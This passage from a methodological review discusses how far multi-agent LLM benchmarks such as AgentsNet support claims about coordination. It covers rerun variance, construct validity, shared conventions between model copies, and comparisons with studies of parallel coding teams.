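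One rerun is not enough to establish why a run failed, because the outcome may change by chance. Luan and colleagues reran 536 failed runs by teams of agents working on web tasks, and a complete rerun reproduced the original failure only 68 percent of the time. The rate rose to 81 percent when they replayed the recorded steps up to a chosen point and ran only the rest afresh. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

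*CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause of a failure if at least one of several replacements for that step leads to success. This rule can easily flag a step that did not cause the failure. If a rerun succeeds 10 percent of the time whatever the change, at least one of five reruns will succeed 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how much a change to one step shifts the distribution of outcomes.

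For Kyle and Dorothy, a designer could run three versions 20 times each: the original messages, the messages with the added request, and the messages with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. This takes 1,920 calls. If 12 of the 20 runs with the request succeed, compared with 2 of 20 for each of the other versions, the missing request was very likely a cause of the failure. However, the model may rarely write a sentence like the handwritten one itself. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps the earlier conversation fixed and samples other messages for one agent. To estimate how often outdated information causes failures, the designer would repeat the test on a random sample of runs with that label.

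## Deciding which capability claims a score supports

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 80 percent of AgentsNet instances on average. This score almost directly supports the claim that the model solved most of these particular graph puzzles. Claims that its copies can organise themselves, or that a company could trust a team of them with its software, need evidence beyond this score.

### Construct validity

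Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can measure a trait such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model benchmarks by dividing each one into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In AgentsNet, the phenomenon is coordination, the tasks are colouring and the other four problems, and the metric is the share of fully correct solutions. The inference from score to claim can fail at any of these steps. In the consensus task, for example, the metric records whether all agents gave the same answer, but agents that always answer 0 would pass without coordinating.

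Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. AgentsNet does better than most on statistics because it reports standard errors. It does less well on the recommendation to measure the components of an ability separately. Grötschla and colleagues want to measure how well agents form strategies, organise themselves and communicate, but every AgentsNet score combines all three.

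Comparing scores across tests can show whether the tests measure the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria. Convergent validity means scores on tests of the same ability rise and fall together. Discriminant validity means these scores are less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities.

The published AgentsNet scores allow a rough check of how closely results on different tasks are related. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Across the ten models, the correlations among the conflict tasks (colouring, matching and vertex cover) are 0.81 to 0.94, and the correlation between the two agreement tasks (leader election and consensus) is 0.95. Correlations between a conflict task and an agreement task are only 0.53 to 0.72.

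The simplest statistical model for such data, the latent factor model, treats each score as a multiple of a hidden ability plus an error. If a single ability lay behind all five tasks, the correlation between any two would be the product of how strongly each reflects that ability. It would follow that

r(colouring, matching) × r(leader election, consensus) = r(colouring, leader election) × r(matching, consensus).

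The left side is 0.89 and the right side is 0.30, which suggests that avoiding conflicts and reaching agreement are partly separate abilities. However, ten models is a small sample. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.05 on colouring and 0.86 on leader election, and excluding it raises the correlation between those two tasks from 0.56 to 0.74.

High correlations also don't show that either ability is coordination, because they would also appear if some models were better at everything. A designer could check this by giving a single agent the whole graph. If the single-agent scores predicted how the networks rank on AgentsNet as well as another coordination test did, AgentsNet would mainly be measuring graph reasoning.

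### Six claims and what they require

The table lists six claims in order of strength.

| Claim | What the design needs | AgentsNet | Later designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model solves these instances under this prompt | A correct checker, public prompts and graphs, a fixed model version | Almost | Mostly, though some run counts and formulas are unclear |
| Model A beats model B here | The same graphs for both, enough runs, error bars | For large gaps | Rarely; Silo-Bench ran each configuration once |
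| Agents can organise themselves | No supplied method, runs without messages, networks of mixed models | No supplied method, but neither of the others | ALEM has runs without messages |
| Agents make use of the graph | Graphs of equal size and degree, and too few rounds to gather everything | No | Some vary distance at a fixed size |
| Networks fail beyond a certain size | Several strong models and prompts, constant distance and degree, single-agent and coded baselines | No | Silo-Bench has single-agent runs; Rachmut and colleagues have a coded baseline |
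| Real agent teams will succeed or fail | Results for the same models on the benchmark and on real work | No | No |

### What one model did, and which did better

Even the weakest claim depends on knowing which model produced the score. Grötschla and colleagues list two preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 03-25 and 05-06, but publish only one set of scores for it. They give no dated version for GPT-4.1 mini or o4-mini. Someone who repeats the test using the same model name may be testing a slightly different model.

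The claim that a model solved certain instances is true even if the model relied on memory, but stronger claims depend on where its solutions came from. Bean and colleagues point out that test questions can end up in training data, and that procedurally generated tasks help keep a benchmark up to date. Anyone can generate new graphs for AgentsNet, which makes memorised answers useless. A model can still recall a textbook algorithm, though, as o4-mini probably did when its agent Henry proposed priority numbers. A high score could therefore show that agents can apply a known method without showing that they can invent one.

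Comparing models requires more runs, as calculated earlier, and the result also depends on what is held constant. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were effectively tied per attempt on AgentsNet, but Gemini cost about a twentieth as much to run, so a comparison at equal cost would favour it.

### Self-organisation or shared habits

Because the agents in an AgentsNet run are copies of one model, they may succeed by making the same choices, even if they communicate badly.

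How much shared habits help copies of the same model depends on the task. A network in which every agent gives the same answer passes consensus but fails the other four tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.73 on vertex cover is therefore much better evidence of self-organisation than its 0.99 on consensus. Shared habits can still help with vertex cover, because copies that all think of using alphabetical order have less to negotiate.

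Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested what happens when partners cannot agree on a convention in advance. In one of their nine games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off as a free signal, but the two have never agreed on what the light means. Alice can also pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. (Either player can also end the game for a small reward.)

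Suppose Bob always acts on the signal, and p is the probability that both players give the light the same meaning. Acting on the signal then yields 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average, which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. If the two meanings match only by chance, p is 0.5 and the average is 0.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat, so it did well with copies of itself. In one game, its partner GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean the dog. Both models described their own convention as the usual or natural one. Over ten games per pairing, pairs of different models generally scored well below the guaranteed 5 points. A benchmark that paired Gemini only with itself would have given it full credit for coordination, although its success depended on a habit that other models did not share.

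Copies of a model do not always share a habit either. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each playing with its own copies, had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy did not help. When told this, GPT-5.2 as Alice removed the wall only about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect of shared habits for each model.

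Testing networks that mix models would help show whether agents agree by communicating or because they share a default answer. Suppose that in a consensus task without communication, copies of model A always answer 0 and copies of model B always answer 1. A network of only A or only B then scores 100 percent, but a mixed network scores zero. If the mixed network succeeds once messages are allowed, the agents must have used them to agree. A designer would need to run an all-A network, an all-B network, and a mixed network both with and without messages.

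A mixed network's score should be attributed to the combination of models and their positions in the network. In the maze experiments by Davidson and colleagues, results for mixed pairs depended strongly on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 began by defining a coordinate system, giving the starting position and asking for the missing cells, while GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the map's symbols meant. Pairs that included a weak model did much better if a stronger one wrote the opening messages before handing over. In AgentsNet, all agents write at once, so none speaks first, but a strong model with many neighbours might have a similar influence. A designer should therefore assign models to positions at random and repeat each graph with the models' positions swapped.

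### Whether agents use the graph

Grötschla and colleagues also ask whether agents can use the structure of their network effectively. AgentsNet forces agents to communicate along the edges of a graph, but it doesn't show whether they use that structure well, because agents with enough rounds to gather the whole graph can solve a colouring task without a local method.

The same graph also determines who can communicate and whose answers can conflict, so changing a star into a chain changes both. A designer could separate them by keeping the conflicts fixed and sending messages over a different graph in which every agent has as many neighbours as before. In colouring, an agent would then have to coordinate with some agents it could reach only through others. If the score hardly changed, agents were gaining little from direct contact with those whose answers could conflict with theirs.

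*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* makes the much stronger claim that communication structure, rather than agent intelligence, governs coordination. Its evidence is that only fully connected networks reached consensus consistently on the AgentsNet tasks. The proposed explanation is that every agent must receive information from every other agent within the available rounds.

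That explanation does not fit the task, because AgentsNet agents have no starting values to share. It also conflicts with the original results, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached consensus in every published run on all three graph families, with up to 16 agents. The newer study used one model for its network comparison and ran each configuration once, so it could not measure how much model ability matters. Ability mattered a great deal in the original runs, where leader election scores on the same graphs ranged from 0.19 to 1.00 across models.

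The study also reports that fully connected networks converged in three rounds at every size. These networks have a diameter (D) of 1 and the round limit is 2D + 1, so three rounds may only be the length of the run. To show that structure matters more than the model, a study would need to test several models on each structure, with enough repeats to compare the two effects.

### Why a low score is weak evidence of inability

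One successful run shows that a network can solve a task under some conditions, but a failed run shows only that it didn't solve the task under the conditions tested. To argue that no network of a certain size can coordinate, a designer would have to try many reasonable conditions, because small changes in them can greatly affect the result.

Prompts are one example. Hayler and colleagues gave agents a short set of principles for avoiding arbitrary conventions. With these in the prompt, agents in the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall and collected the guaranteed 5 points. The principles lowered failure rates in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but they also discouraged agents from forming useful conventions during play. The guidance study also showed that a description of the helper functions could greatly reduce errors in colouring.

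The required format also affects scores, especially for small models. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* includes a test of single models on commonsense questions. Qwen-7B got 69.9 percent right without a written plan and 74.0 percent with a free-form plan. When it had to write a plan in a fixed template before answering, it broke the template on 41.0 percent of questions and got only 37.6 percent right. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 never broke the template. AgentsNet lets agents retry after invalid JSON, which probably reduces this effect, but a weak model's low score can still reflect trouble with the format.

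Earlier comparisons showed that the number of rounds and the communication channel also affect scores. A designer who wants to argue that the agents cannot do a task could test every combination of prompt, channel and round budget. Two options for each would give eight conditions, and failure in all eight would be far more convincing than failure in one.

Most published scores also come from models that are now old or small. The original AgentsNet table covers models from mid-2025, and the run with 100 agents used only Gemini 2.0 Flash, so its near-zero scores don't set an upper limit for other models. The studies of consensus with starting values used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

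The newest related results found, from November 2026, come from different tasks: the relay test by Kostromin and colleagues, described earlier, and the cat-and-dog game, in which Hayler and colleagues also tested some newer models. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Newer models are therefore not always better at coordinating with an unfamiliar partner, and their AgentsNet scores can't be predicted from general progress.

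Grötschla and colleagues expect AgentsNet to remain useful as models improve, because designers can always generate larger networks. Larger networks keep the test difficult, but they do not necessarily test coordination better. If each agent were right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, a network of 1,000 would still succeed only 37 percent of the time under strict scoring, which requires every agent to be right. Harder conditions at a fixed size, such as longer paths, mixed models or fewer rounds than the network's diameter, would show more clearly what improved.

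### From graph puzzles to coding teams

Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. AgentsNet uses none, but its designers give each task a practical interpretation. Colouring could assign different roles to agents that work together, vertex cover could choose monitors that see every interaction, and leader election could select a planner. These uses are plausible, but many current systems avoid such coordination problems. Davidson and colleagues note that developers rely heavily on fixed communication protocols or a central coordinator.

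Grötschla and colleagues name three further limits of their design. The agents act in synchronous rounds, the agents within each network are identical, and all agents cooperate and follow the protocol. Real systems often lack these features, and the researchers say it is unclear how well performance would transfer to asynchronous or changing communication.

The most direct evidence on practical teams comes from Mieczkowski and colleagues, who gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty small programming tasks. Each team used copies of a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Some sets had mostly independent tasks, while others had long chains in which each task depended on the one before.

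They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a job can go when several processors share it. If a fraction p of the work can be divided among s processors and the rest must be done alone, the speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With five agents and 90 percent of the work divisible, the speedup is 1/(0.1 + 0.18) = 3.57. Adding more agents could never raise it above 10, because the indivisible tenth of the work would still take as long as before.

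When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, teams gained most on the sets with the most independent tasks, as the law predicts. The speedup on those sets was typically 2.19, significantly below the predicted values, which average 2.74 for teams of two to five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall. Claude Sonnet 4.6's speedup, taken alone, was not significantly below the prediction.

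Agents could in principle exceed the speedup that Amdahl's law predicts for these tasks. The law assumes that nobody else can work during the indivisible part, but here one agent could work through a chain while the others did independent tasks. The most divisible set had 18 independent tasks and a chain of two. If every task took equally long, five agents could do four each and finish five times as fast as one. The real shortfall may therefore be larger than the comparison with the predicted speedup of 3.57 suggests.

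In a second experiment, agents had to choose their own tasks, which is closer to what AgentsNet tests. The table compares the two experiments.

| Measure, median | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents choose tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Test failures along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Extra time the slowest agent took per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup of 0.88 means that the typical team was slower than a single agent. This figure is probably too favourable. Mieczkowski and colleagues made 91 repeats of self-organised runs that had timed out, and excluded runs that never finished. Assigned teams needed no repeats. The agents also marked their own tasks complete, and the program did not check that the finished code passed its tests.

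Some of the coding teams' failures closely resemble those in AgentsNet. In one run, three copies of Gemini 3 Flash all claimed the first task at once, with one planning to round numbers to three decimal places and another to two. Samuel and Tyler had the same problem when they moved to the same group in the same round. The theory of symmetry breaking therefore helps explain what goes wrong in coding teams, but the resemblance does not show that a model's AgentsNet score predicts how well its teams will write code.

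AgentsNet also leaves out trade-offs that practical teams face. When agents chose their own tasks, slow agents caused less delay because faster ones could take over unfinished work. AgentsNet cannot measure this benefit, since every agent waits for the next round. Its scores also don't penalize token use. On coding sets with long chains, teams with assigned tasks used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent for an average speedup of only 1.13 times.

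### Parallel coding agents that cannot see each other's work

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) studied another kind of coordination failure, in which two agents change the same software at the same time and each change works alone, but the combination fails. For example, one agent might make a shop's program faster by storing a copy of each price, while another adds a way to update many prices at once. If the update changes only the original prices, customers will still see the old prices.

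Their benchmark, STALE, counts tests that pass with each change alone and fail when both are present. This excludes failures that either agent caused without the other. The benchmark gave very different results on two sets of tasks from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites:

- On 417 pairs of changes from the project's history, agents interfered with each other in one of 834 runs.
- On tasks built around 12 real Django functions, where a script changed how a function worked while an agent wrote code that used it, interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs.

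When the agent received an accurate message about the other change, 89 of the 108 constructed runs succeeded, so most of the failures without that message came from missing information rather than an inability to write the code. But the message described a finished change, and agents working at the same time may have only unfinished plans to share.

Neither failure rate measures how often the problem occurs in practice. Xia and colleagues built one set to produce conflicts, and the historical changes had already been reviewed. They also excluded pairs whose text conflicted, about 36 percent of candidates in a representative batch. AgentsNet is also a constructed test, so a company can learn little from its failure rates about how often its own agents will fail.

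The study also shows how grading can create false coordination failures. At first, Xia and colleagues ran both agents' tests on the combined changes, but only one agent's tests on each change alone. If one change alone broke the other agent's test, the failure seemed to come from combining the changes. Nearly all the apparent interference in the historical pairs disappeared when the researchers ran the same tests in every condition and discarded the agents' edits to test files. A designer who compares an agent network with a single agent should likewise use the same checker for both.

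Testing whether AgentsNet predicts practical success would require scores for the same models on AgentsNet and on practical tasks. The published scores cannot be used for this, because no model in the original AgentsNet table appears in the study by Mieczkowski and colleagues. A designer could run ten current models on AgentsNet and on self-organised coding tasks. With ten models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The designer would also need to measure how well each model codes alone, because a generally stronger model may do better on both tests. AgentsNet would be useful for choosing a team's model if it improved on predictions made from the single-agent scores.
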